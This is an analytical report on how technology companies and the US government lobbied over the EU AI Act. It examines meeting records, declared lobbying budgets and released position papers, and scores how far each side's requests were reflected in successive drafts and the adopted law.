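National registers do not reliably fill the gap. The Bundestag lobby register's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) shows that OpenAI first registered in Germany in April 2024, four months after negotiators agreed on the Act. The register's *Mistral* (2026) shows that Mistral, the French start-up that became prominent in the final negotiations, registered only in August 2026.

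More recent counts are larger but not directly comparable. Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reports that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which also found that AI was the most lobbied topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The totals include meetings on subjects other than AI. By then every MEP also had to log meetings, so some of the apparent growth since 2023 must come from better record-keeping.

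In other ways the records have become harder to use. According to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?*, the Commission has stopped labelling its meetings by topic, so researchers must again guess the subject from the description. MEPs may also enter the same organisation under several names. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) reports that only slightly more than half of MEPs log lobbyists in a way that lets researchers match each one to its register entry. For the rest, researchers cannot routinely check what kind of organisation an MEP met or what resources it had.

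### What the declared budgets show

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the yearly amounts that technology companies and their associations declare in the Transparency Register.

| Year | Organisations covered | Declared yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 in the technology sector | €97 million |
| 2023 | The technology sector | €113 million |
| 2025 | 733 in the technology sector | €151 million |
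| 2026 | The 23 biggest technology spenders only | €73 million |

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that declared spending rose by 55.6% between 2021 and 2025. Part of the increase came from new registrants. The 2021 total covered 612 organisations, according to Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field*, and the 2025 total covered 733, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). Average spending per organisation therefore rose by 30%, from about €158,000 to €206,000, before allowing for inflation. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* reports that the sector's lobbying staff grew from the equivalent of 699 full-time posts in 2023 to 890 in 2025.

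*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl with Corporate Europe Observatory, includes only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so its €73 million for 2026 does not mean that spending halved. The 23 technology organisations on the list had raised their combined spending by 57.8% since 2020. Meta declared €10 million or more, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Technology outspent finance, whose biggest lobbyists declared a combined €66.75 million.

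Some of these self-declared figures are badly wrong. In 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries, which led to corrections totalling €47.7 million across all industries. Nine business lobbies that had declared too little raised their declarations by a combined €2.45 million. The other 95% came from lobbyists reducing inflated figures or leaving the register.

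LobbyControl nevertheless thinks, for some good reasons, that its total for the biggest spenders is too low. The total uses the bottom of each declared bracket and misses any company that wrongly declares less than €1 million. LobbyControl also removes implausibly high entries before adding up the rest, and it removed 16 in 2026. But given the confirmed errors, it isn't safe to assume that the register always understates what companies spend.

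The budgets are even weaker evidence of influence. In *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, von Eynern and Schnock think the technology sector's rising spending is probably linked to the Commission's adoption of its demands in the Digital Omnibus. It may be, but companies also spend more when they expect a law to cost them more, or when they see that officials have become more receptive. Either would make spending and success rise together even if the extra money changed nothing.

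Sector totals are least informative about newer AI companies. Agence Europe names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among those adding to the rise, but the total does not show their declared budgets and lobbying staff separately. Disclosures of lobbying in the United States give some idea of scale. Anthropic spent $1.6 million there in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, a record for both, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Both companies had done little lobbying in Washington a few years earlier, so these sums are a poor guide to what they spent on the AI Act in 2023.

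Mistral is a reason to doubt that access closely follows spending. It had 22 employees when the Act was nearing adoption, yet its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after its founding in April 2023. A declared budget would not show that a former French digital minister was lobbying for the company, or that governments wanted a European competitor to OpenAI.

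### Do richer groups get more meetings?

In the master's thesis *Who has access?* (University of Twente), Kappert (2023) tried to test statistically whether existing theories of access, particularly theories about resources, fit the AI Act. Kappert compared organisations at a single point in time, using data on lobbyists from Integrity Watch EU, a database that Transparency International EU builds from official records.

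Kappert used regression models and t-tests. The regressions estimate how access varies with a characteristic such as budget while holding others constant, and the t-tests check whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain. Kappert could not confirm any of the mechanisms tested. A cluster analysis, which sorts organisations by similarity, suggested a different way of grouping them. Kappert warns that the sample was small and that the results do not generalise.

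This result is weak evidence that resources made no difference. A small sample can easily miss a real effect, and flaws in the budget figures and meeting logs make one even harder to detect. Such data can also easily miss companies that never registered or never got a meeting. The thesis does show that a link between money and access on the AI Act should not be treated as statistically established. For closed negotiations, Kappert recommends qualitative research instead.

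### What would a fair share be?

Businesses had most of the recorded meetings, but there is no agreed standard for what their share should have been. Half is a convenient benchmark for a sensitivity test, but no EU rule sets it as a target.

Companies and trade associations made up about 47% of the Transparency Register in 2026 (over 8,250 of more than 17,500 organisations), according to LobbyControl. Business's share of AI meetings in 2023 was well above 47% in both Parliament and the Commission. But the register includes only organisations that can afford to lobby and think it worth the trouble, so its balance is not obviously fair either.

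Civil society seems to have had worse access on AI than on EU policy in general. It had 12% of the meetings on AI in Corporate Europe Observatory's first count for 2023. Across all subjects, NGOs had 22% of meetings with commissioners' personal staff under the Commission that negotiated the AI Act, and 16% under its successor, according to figures from the news service Table.Media cited by LobbyControl. The two counts cover slightly different officials, though. The gap may also have been small if the later figure of 78% for business is right, because everyone outside business would then have had 22% of the AI meetings between them.

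Companies also dispute the baseline. After the Act was adopted, Google complained to the Commission about the number of participants in the drafting of the Code of Practice, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* answers that the developers had better access, because they had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting.

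Industry usually defends such imbalances by arguing that officials need the expertise of the firms they regulate. This argument has some merit. In 2023 only a few companies had trained models like GPT-4, and outsiders could not easily find out how those companies tested their models or what a proposed requirement would cost them. OpenAI regularly demonstrated ChatGPT in its meetings with MEPs, which would have been useful to people writing rules for it.

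A company with something to lose can choose which facts to share, and officials have trouble spotting what it leaves out unless they also hear from informed outsiders. University researchers had been publishing on the biases and other risks of large models for years. If the Commission chose its meetings mainly for expertise, its senior officials should have met these researchers more than once in the 97 meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory first counted.

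## Company papers released under freedom-of-information requests

Meeting logs seldom record what lobbyists asked for, but some requests appear in position papers and official minutes that journalists and campaigners obtained from public bodies. In these documents, the largest AI companies asked for detailed changes to the AI Act's wording. Most of the changes would have reduced the companies' duties.

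The released papers are only part of what companies sent. The Commission and Sweden, one of 27 governments in the Council, released most of them. The people who requested them were mainly investigating large American companies, so the collection is a poor guide to what European manufacturers, campaign groups or start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted. It also leaves out whatever lobbyists said by phone or in person. Companies may also have asked for more in these papers than they expected to get.

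### OpenAI's White Paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which is quoted in Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials understood that OpenAI feared "overregulation", but that its staff did not say what good regulation would look like.

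In September 2022, OpenAI sent European Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper containing four main requests. TIME published the whole document.

The first concerned general-purpose systems. A Council draft of June 2022 exempted providers that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, but withdrew the exemption if a provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would give companies a reason not to look for misuse. It wanted to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

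The objection was sound, because a company that studied misuse closely could have lost the exemption while a careless rival kept it. But OpenAI's wording would have let a company avoid the high-risk rules based on its own assessments, without requiring an outside check first. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for TIME, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

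OpenAI also opposed an amendment in a parliamentary draft report from April 2022. The amendment would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for human writing, or certain kinds of realistic fake audio and video. OpenAI wanted to rely instead on Article 52, which dealt with telling people that they were using an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. The amendment was so broad that it would have covered a tool for writing birthday greetings, but disclosure is a much lighter duty because it doesn't oblige anyone to test the model for bias.

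OpenAI's third request concerned safety updates. The Act required providers to check again that a high-risk system met the rules, through a new "conformity assessment", after any "substantial modification". OpenAI feared that this would delay urgent fixes, such as updating a system to recognise new forms of hate speech. It proposed exempting safety changes that the provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone. If harm later seemed likely, the provider would have to undo the change and get it assessed. The request was reasonable, but it left the provider to judge which changes were safe, and a fix for one problem can cause another. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that the requirement might not apply to it, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems.

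Finally, OpenAI wanted to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment. It said the draft could cover software that helped people write job descriptions or exam questions, even if a person edited the results. For employment, it proposed covering systems "intended to make decisions" about people, including by screening applications. OpenAI agreed in its explanation that a system should also be high-risk if employers relied on it as "a primary input" to hiring decisions, but it left those words out of the suggested legal text. Under that text, the maker of a tool that ranked applicants for a human recruiter could have argued that the recruiter made the decision.

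OpenAI did support one change that could have increased regulation, a faster way of adding new uses to the high-risk list.

Perrigo concludes that the lobbying appears to have succeeded, partly because Parliament's June 2023 position omitted the amendment on generated text. But that position was not yet law, and the White Paper cannot show why Parliament dropped the amendment.

OpenAI told TIME that it wrote the overview at the request of EU policymakers, that it was commenting on the draft at the time, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. If policymakers did ask for the paper, the Transparency Register's rules might exempt it. But OpenAI also proposed legal wording that would have reduced its duties, which is lobbying in the ordinary sense.

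On 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the pause letter, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. According to the official record, an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which meant releasing a system and adjusting it as people used it. The employee also said that OpenAI could instruct the system to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had already shown that users could get round such refusals. The signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to establish that a system was safe before releasing it, while OpenAI told officials that it needed to release systems to learn how to make them safer.

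Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, but had also called for "flexibility".

### Clause by clause in 2023

In 2022, Google and Microsoft wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. Schyns quotes a July 2022 paper in which Google told the Commission that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the rules would be difficult or impossible to follow. Microsoft told the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that the Act needed no special section on these systems. After Parliament adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023, the companies focused on the details of those duties.

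| Parliament's text | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts help to test models | Delete the reference | No compulsory external testing | – |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Delete | Delete | The Act is the wrong place to regulate copyright |
| Build models so that their energy use can be logged | Delete, and follow existing rules | Objected | Objected |
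| Label deep fakes, including text | Images, audio and video only | Keep labelling technology voluntary | – |

The most detailed evidence is Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper of 11 September 2023 in which the company marked up the draft law. In October, Google objected to external testing and compulsory labelling. The other entries for Google and Meta come from Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of their papers.

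**Independent experts.** Microsoft said there were too few qualified auditors and that it was unclear who would count as independent. It called Parliament's text "a strict and blanket requirement", which seems an exaggeration, because the text used the words "such as" and named the experts only as an example of a suitable method. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) accepted internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but opposed requiring companies to use outside testers. Google worried that standards were unsettled and that testers might see the secrets of several competing firms. These were real difficulties in 2023. Lawmakers could have dealt with them by phasing in the duty, accrediting testers and binding them to secrecy, but Microsoft proposed deleting the reference to independent experts.

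Microsoft proposed another change to the same clause that was at least as important. Parliament wanted providers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which Microsoft wanted to replace with "identified" risks. It argued that a model builder cannot foresee every use its customers will find. But the change would have given a defence to a company that failed to look for an obvious danger, since it would not have identified that danger. OpenAI had warned about a similar perverse incentive a year earlier.

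EU copyright law already allowed companies to mine text and data for AI training unless the rightsholders opted out. Microsoft argued that requiring a burdensome summary of copyrighted material would discourage such mining, and that companies should only have to show they had a process for respecting opt-outs. But an author who doesn't know what a company used cannot easily tell whether the process worked. As Corporate Europe Observatory points out, Google, Microsoft and Meta had all faced copyright lawsuits, so disclosure could also have helped the people suing them.

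**Environmental reporting.** Parliament wanted developers to make it possible to measure and log a model's use of energy and resources. Microsoft asked to remove this requirement and align the Act with existing and planned reporting rules, including indicators for data centres. This would have avoided duplication, but figures for a whole data centre do not show how much energy any one model uses.

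**Chatbot transparency.** Corporate Europe Observatory says the companies' requests would have freed many chatbots from transparency duties, which is misleading in Microsoft's case. Microsoft wanted to keep Article 52(1), which ensured people knew they were dealing with an AI system, and thought this suited text better than labels. It asked only to exclude text from the separate clause on deep fakes, which covered content that falsely showed people saying or doing things. Under its version, ChatGPT's users would still have known they were talking to a machine, but someone who published an AI-written fake interview would not have had to label it under that clause.

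Microsoft also asked for more discretion over what counted as high-risk. Parliament was willing to let a company argue that a system with a use on the high-risk list posed no significant risk, as long as the company notified the regulator, which then had three months to object. Microsoft wanted companies to keep the assessment on file instead and show it to regulators on request. It said regulators lacked the resources to handle notifications, which may have been true. Without notifications, though, a regulator would have had to suspect a company before it knew to request the assessment.

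By October the negotiators were considering tiers, with extra duties for "very capable" foundation models and for widely used general-purpose systems. Google argued that the amount of computation, the number of users and the quantity of training data were poor measures of risk. It said two models might take the same computation to train even if only one developer checked its data and tested for safety. Google preferred tests of what a model did, and compared this with crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how the factory built it.

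This is a good argument against treating computation as a direct measure of danger. But Google conceded that the tests it preferred were not yet established, and that a model's capability was not the same as its risk either. A computation threshold is practical because a company can usually work out before training whether it will cross it. The crash-test comparison is also hard to reconcile with Google's opposition to compulsory external testing, since people trust crash tests partly because carmakers do not assess their own results.

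In its October paper, Google recommended that negotiators reject the tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Corporate Europe Observatory misreports this as a recommendation to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. For the most advanced models, Google proposed that the Commission draw up a code of practice with industry and AI experts. This was less strict than the negotiators' proposal because it left the details to voluntary codes.

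### Meta's 134-page table

Meta sent member states a 134-page document in the four-column format used by the trilogue negotiators. The last column, headed "Meta's suggestion", contained new wording for dozens of articles and reasons for the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained the documents from Sweden and published them, says that only an organisation with many full-time lobbyists could produce this much detail and that rights groups struggle to compete. That is probably right. All three institutions had published the positions compared in the table, so it is not evidence of secret access.

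Ready-made wording saves officials work but also makes lobbying easier to trace. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with Corporate Europe Observatory, compares Microsoft's suggestions for a different EU measure, on the energy use of data centres, with the text the Commission adopted. The passages keeping information about individual data centres confidential are almost identical. The lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the same amendments, so the match does not show which of the two persuaded the Commission. But it is strong evidence that lobbying changed the text, because officials are unlikely to have written nearly the same sentences independently.

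The evidence from the AI Act papers is weaker because TIME and Corporate Europe Observatory mostly cite drafts that moved toward a company's position, rather than drafts that copied its wording.

### Did Microsoft have inside knowledge?

In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked member states to focus the rules on "only the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". The press first reported four days later that negotiators were considering a tiered approach with a top category of very capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft clearly had inside knowledge of the trilogues. An anonymous technology expert told the group that the company's lobbyists "detect everything".

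The sentence does not prove that Microsoft had a source, though it may well have had one. It states what Microsoft wanted, and Google had asked for much the same thing in early September, when it told member states that the Act should focus on the most capable models in high-risk uses. Microsoft's own September paper had already singled out "new and highly capable" models as the ones it had promised to let independent experts audit. Microsoft could have built its new position from these ideas.

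Some information about the talks was also public. *Regulatory Outlook*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reported that after the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, one of Parliament's rapporteurs said negotiators were starting to converge on foundation models. Lobbyists could learn from this that a compromise was taking shape, although it did not reveal the tiers.

More detailed information could have come from many sources. A September note by the Council of the EU lists foundation models among the unresolved political issues, and officials from all 27 governments were following the file. The Council restricted the circulation of such papers, marking an October note "LIMITE", for example, but outsiders still learned about them. Bitkom (2023), a position paper by the German digital industry association, cites an informal paper by France and four other governments and a German government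 statement. The Bitkom paper's file name is dated 13 October, the same date as Microsoft's paper.

Others followed within days. On 19 October, the technology trade association CCIA Europe sent the negotiators a letter, *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023). On 24 October, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, described a three-tier proposal from a report that Spain had circulated for that day's trilogue. Both appeared after the press had reported the tiers, so neither is evidence of advance knowledge. But the joint statement shows that companies other than the large American ones knew what was in the negotiators' papers.

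The case against Microsoft would be stronger if its paper had used the negotiators' terminology, as Google's later paper did. Even proof of a leak would show only that Microsoft had access, which does not establish that it had influence.

### The US government's suggestions

The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) reached the Czech presidency while the Council was settling its position. A non-paper is an informal document a government uses to propose ideas without formally committing itself. Schyns dates the U.S. document to September 2022, but Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), a post that quotes the text, dates it to 24 October.

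On general-purpose AI, the American officials made much the same argument as the companies. They said making every provider follow the high-risk rules on risk management would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may know little about how customers use its system. They asked the EU to separate the responsibilities of a system's original maker from those of the firms that use it. They also wanted to delete two provisions if these would force providers to share trade secrets with other companies. The second request could undermine the first, because the firms using a system may need some of that information to comply.

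The officials also asked for a narrower definition of AI, risk assessments of individual systems instead of whole categories, and an appeals process for companies that thought a high-risk label was wrong. Schyns notes that these points closely match Silicon Valley's priorities and describes close ties between the two sides. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a US government commission on AI whose members included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

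Companies may have influenced the non-paper, but the overlap alone does not prove it, because governments have their own reasons to protect exporters. Much of the document also deals with matters of direct interest to the US government, which wanted broader exemptions for cooperation with European police and border authorities, and a role for friendly countries in the bodies that would advise on the Act.

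The companies also invoked geopolitics. Days after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, Microsoft asked it where the law would leave Europe "between the US and especially China". Google's Sundar Pichai told the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, that transatlantic cooperation on responsible AI mattered even more after Russia's attack on Ukraine.

The US government suggested its August 2023 edits in a second non-paper. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the government recommended that the experts checking foundation models be "sufficiently" but not necessarily fully independent. This was closer to Parliament's text than Microsoft's request a few weeks later to remove the independent experts altogether.

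### Industry-funded groups and experts

Schyns's February 2023 investigation also covered lobbying that was not done in a technology company's name. Its main example is a September 2022 joint statement against covering general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022) announces that ten industry associations supported the statement. Microsoft created BSA, a software trade association, in 1988. Sebastiano Toffaletti, the head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the small firms in his network to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting the makers of general-purpose AI would shift the cost of complying to the small firms that used it.

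Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it said that sponsors had no vote and that it formed its positions with its member associations. It also pointed out that the proposed rules would cover many European start-ups. Both groups' positions were reasonable, because small firms that build general-purpose systems and small firms that buy them have opposite interests. Officials have reason to ask whom Allied for Startups was speaking for, but the sponsorship does not show that its members disagreed with it. Three MEPs had complained about "covert misleading ways" of lobbying by groups of this kind on an earlier law, the Digital Services Act.

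Schyns also examined the 52-member expert group that advised the Commission before it drafted the Act. Nearly half the members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Nine of the members from universities and civil society had funding ties to large technology companies. One of them, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded professorship and worked at CEPS, a think tank that later led a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment. Another, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, joined a short-lived Google advisory council while serving in the group. Both said they saw no conflict of interest.

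Funding can affect which questions researchers ask, but a list of funders does not show that the funding changed their advice. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, gave more direct evidence. He said the group had deleted the "red lines", the uses of AI it would have declared non-negotiable, and he called the process "ethics-washing". This is one participant's account, and it does not establish who was responsible for the deletion. The group did its main work in 2018 and 2019, well before the EU began arguing over general-purpose AI, so that work offers little evidence about the clauses that the companies fought over in 2023.

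### Were the companies hypocritical?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. In 2026 OpenAI promised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to keep strengthening its approach to compliance with the Act.

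According to the released papers, Microsoft accepted in September 2023 that providers of foundation models should examine their data sources for bias and write technical documentation for their customers. It also supported giving an AI Office within the Commission power over especially serious cases. The papers therefore do not support the sweeping claim in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that technology companies called for regulation in public but "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models" in private.

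Some of the resistance was public. In April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued at a public event sponsored by Google that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Trade associations published their objections in papers such as Bitkom's and in DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). Altman had already criticised the Act in front of reporters before TIME published OpenAI's White Paper.

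A company can also favour regulation and oppose a particular clause without contradicting itself. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems. The White Paper, written eight months earlier, opposed treating GPT-3 and an image generator as high-risk by default. Someone could sincerely want strict rules for the most powerful systems but not for less powerful ones.

What a company proposed in place of a clause it disliked is more revealing. OpenAI's alternative to the misuse rule still included some duties, although they depended heavily on its own judgement. Microsoft did worse on the clause about independent experts. Digital Watch's *Microsoft’s support for the EU AI Act* reports that the company had publicly endorsed the Act, and Microsoft told officials that it had promised to arrange expert audits of its most capable new models. Yet it asked the EU to remove the experts for every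 model, when it could have asked to limit the clause to those models. Six weeks later, on 26 October 2023, it publicly supported a global licensing regime for frontier models, the most advanced ones, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. By then it was also asking the EU to concentrate on the most capable models, so its private and public positions had moved closer together.

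Leufer's criticism of OpenAI also applies to Microsoft here. He told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety work but said no when they offered to make that work the legal minimum. The one respectable reason to refuse is that a law may fix today's methods in place while the technology changes. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and its competitors never have to make one.

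## Comparing what groups asked for with what the law says

The released papers record what companies requested, which can be compared with the law to see how much they got. For general-purpose AI, this measure of preference attainment depends heavily on which draft is the starting point. The law is worse for the largest model builders than the Commission's 2021 proposal, but better for them than the strictest ideas in Parliament.

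### How the method works

Researchers place each group's request and the final decision on a scale for one disputed issue, then measure how far each request is from the decision. In an invented example, the scale covers what the law should require of companies that build general AI models, from 0 (no duties) to 10 (all general models count as high-risk). A company's request is at 2, a rights group's is at 9, and the final law is at 5.

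The company is 3 points from the law and the rights group is 4 points away, so the company did slightly better on distance alone. But distance alone ignores where the rules stood before the bargaining. Dür and colleagues therefore use a measure that takes the starting point into account:

success = (distance from request to starting point) − (distance from request to outcome)

A positive score means that the decision moved the rules closer to what the group wanted.

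| Starting point | Company (asks for 2) | Rights group (asks for 9) |
|---|---|---|
| A strict draft at 7 | 5 − 3 = +2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| No duties, at 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 9 − 4 = +5 |

The law counts as a win for the company when compared with the strict draft and as a loss when compared with having no duties, even though the requests and the law are the same.

Dür and colleagues start from the rules that would apply if the negotiations failed, because they want to judge the whole legislative process. A comparison with a later draft shows only who gained ground after that draft appeared.

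One case concerned noise from car tyres. Tyre and car makers wanted to keep the existing limits, which put them at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Environmental groups, at 100, wanted a limit of 71 decibels for every passenger-car tyre. The EU settled on limits of 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width, and a Commission official placed this outcome at 75. The limits had moved 75 points away from the manufacturers' position and 75 points towards the environmental groups' position, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

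Duties on AI companies are harder to place on a scale than noise limits because they have no natural unit like the decibel. Someone has to decide whether an outside audit should count for more than a public summary of training data. No single number describes a law well if it is strict about a few models and lenient about the rest.

### Four versions of the rules on general models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose AI. A firm that sold a system for a high-risk use had to meet the high-risk requirements, even if it had built the system on somebody else's model. The proposal mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" only in its preamble, as companies that should cooperate with such firms.

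The Council first moved towards explicitly exempting model builders. In November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, a draft stated that supplying a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the law. France reversed course after taking over the presidency in January 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, member states discussed a French text on 17 May that defined these systems and included open-source ones. Governments were therefore considering duties for model builders six months before ChatGPT appeared, while Google and Microsoft were asking them not to.

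The Council kept this approach in its position of December 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, the position added a new part to the law, Title IA, for general-purpose AI systems, which have many possible uses. If such a system could serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted them in "implementing acts", detailed rules that it adopts after the main law without a vote in Parliament. Providers could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

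Parliament instead proposed rules for all foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the MEPs' definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, test the models, document them and register them in an EU database. Generative models, which produce text or images, would have further duties, including safeguards against illegal content and a summary of copyrighted training data. Parliament adopted this position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

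The Act adopted after the negotiations of late 2023 splits general-purpose models into two groups. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm.

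The Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

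The table shows where the four texts fall on the scale from the invented example. The scores are rough judgements, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by a point or two.

| Text | Duties on builders of general models | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | None specific to general models | 0 to 1 |
| Council position, 2022 | High-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would settle later, with an opt-out | 2 to 8 |
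| Parliament position, 2023 | Separate duties for all foundation models | 5 to 6 |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models | 3 |
| | Testing and risk reduction as well for models with systemic risk | 5 to 6 |

The range for the Council is wide because its text could have led to either something close to the full high-risk rules or a light set of paperwork duties, depending on what the Commission wrote later and how many providers used the opt-out. Companies disliked this uncertainty. In a paper on the Council's position, Bitkom (2022) rejected the plan to leave "this central question" to the EU's administration because the consequences for companies could be so large.

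In 2022 Google and Microsoft wanted the Act to leave out general-purpose AI, which puts them at 0. On any plausible scoring, the adopted Act was further from their position than the 2021 proposal, because it gave model builders duties that the proposal did not. But it was closer to their position than the rapporteurs' suggestion of February 2023, which would have treated ChatGPT-like systems as high-risk and belongs at about 8 or 9.

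OpenAI's result is less clear. Its White Paper accepted some conditions on model builders, so its request belongs at about 2. Compared with the 2021 proposal, OpenAI neither gained nor lost much on ordinary models, and it lost on the most powerful ones. These results are weak evidence because a one-point adjustment could change them. OpenAI's gain over the February 2023 suggestion is large enough that such an adjustment would not erase it.

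Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) describes the Council's position as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal. This is fair overall, since the Council narrowed the definition of AI and the list of high-risk systems, but it was stricter than the Commission on general models.

### How OpenAI's requests fared

Perrigo reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had proposed amendments that lawmakers later made to "the final text of the E.U. law". That text was Parliament's negotiating position, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023) describes as the third proposed version of the Act. Perrigo's sentence also mentions the negotiations still to come, but a reader could easily think the article describes the finished law.

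The next table scores the four main requests in OpenAI's White Paper of September 2022 against all four texts.

| OpenAI's request | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt providers that rule out high-risk uses and take reasonable steps against misuse | Not needed | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Rely on disclosure, and don't make realistic generated content high-risk | Met | Met | Met | Met |
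| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | Not met | Not met | Slightly met | Slightly met |
| Narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment | Not met | Mostly met | Partly met | Partly met |

**Exemption for general-purpose systems.** The Council offered an opt-out but kept the condition about misuse that OpenAI had objected to. Parliament's duties for foundation models had no opt-out, and neither do the adopted duties for general-purpose models. But the adopted Act does not treat all of OpenAI's systems as high-risk by default, which was the company's underlying worry. The Act also keeps a small part of the opt-out, because a provider that has clearly ruled out changing its AI system into a high-risk one need not give the system's documentation to a firm that makes that change anyway.

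**Generated content.** This request was the most successful, but it was also the easiest to grant. The contested amendment was never in the Commission's or the Council's text, so only Parliament had to change anything, by dropping the idea from its own draft. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That accurately describes the outcome. The adopted Act goes further than the disclosure rules OpenAI was content with, because it requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can detect.

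**Safety updates.** No version contained the exemption for safety updates that OpenAI wanted. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Parliament's definition of the term excluded changes that the provider had planned for at the start, and so does the adopted one. This helps with scheduled updates but not with urgent fixes for unforeseen dangers.

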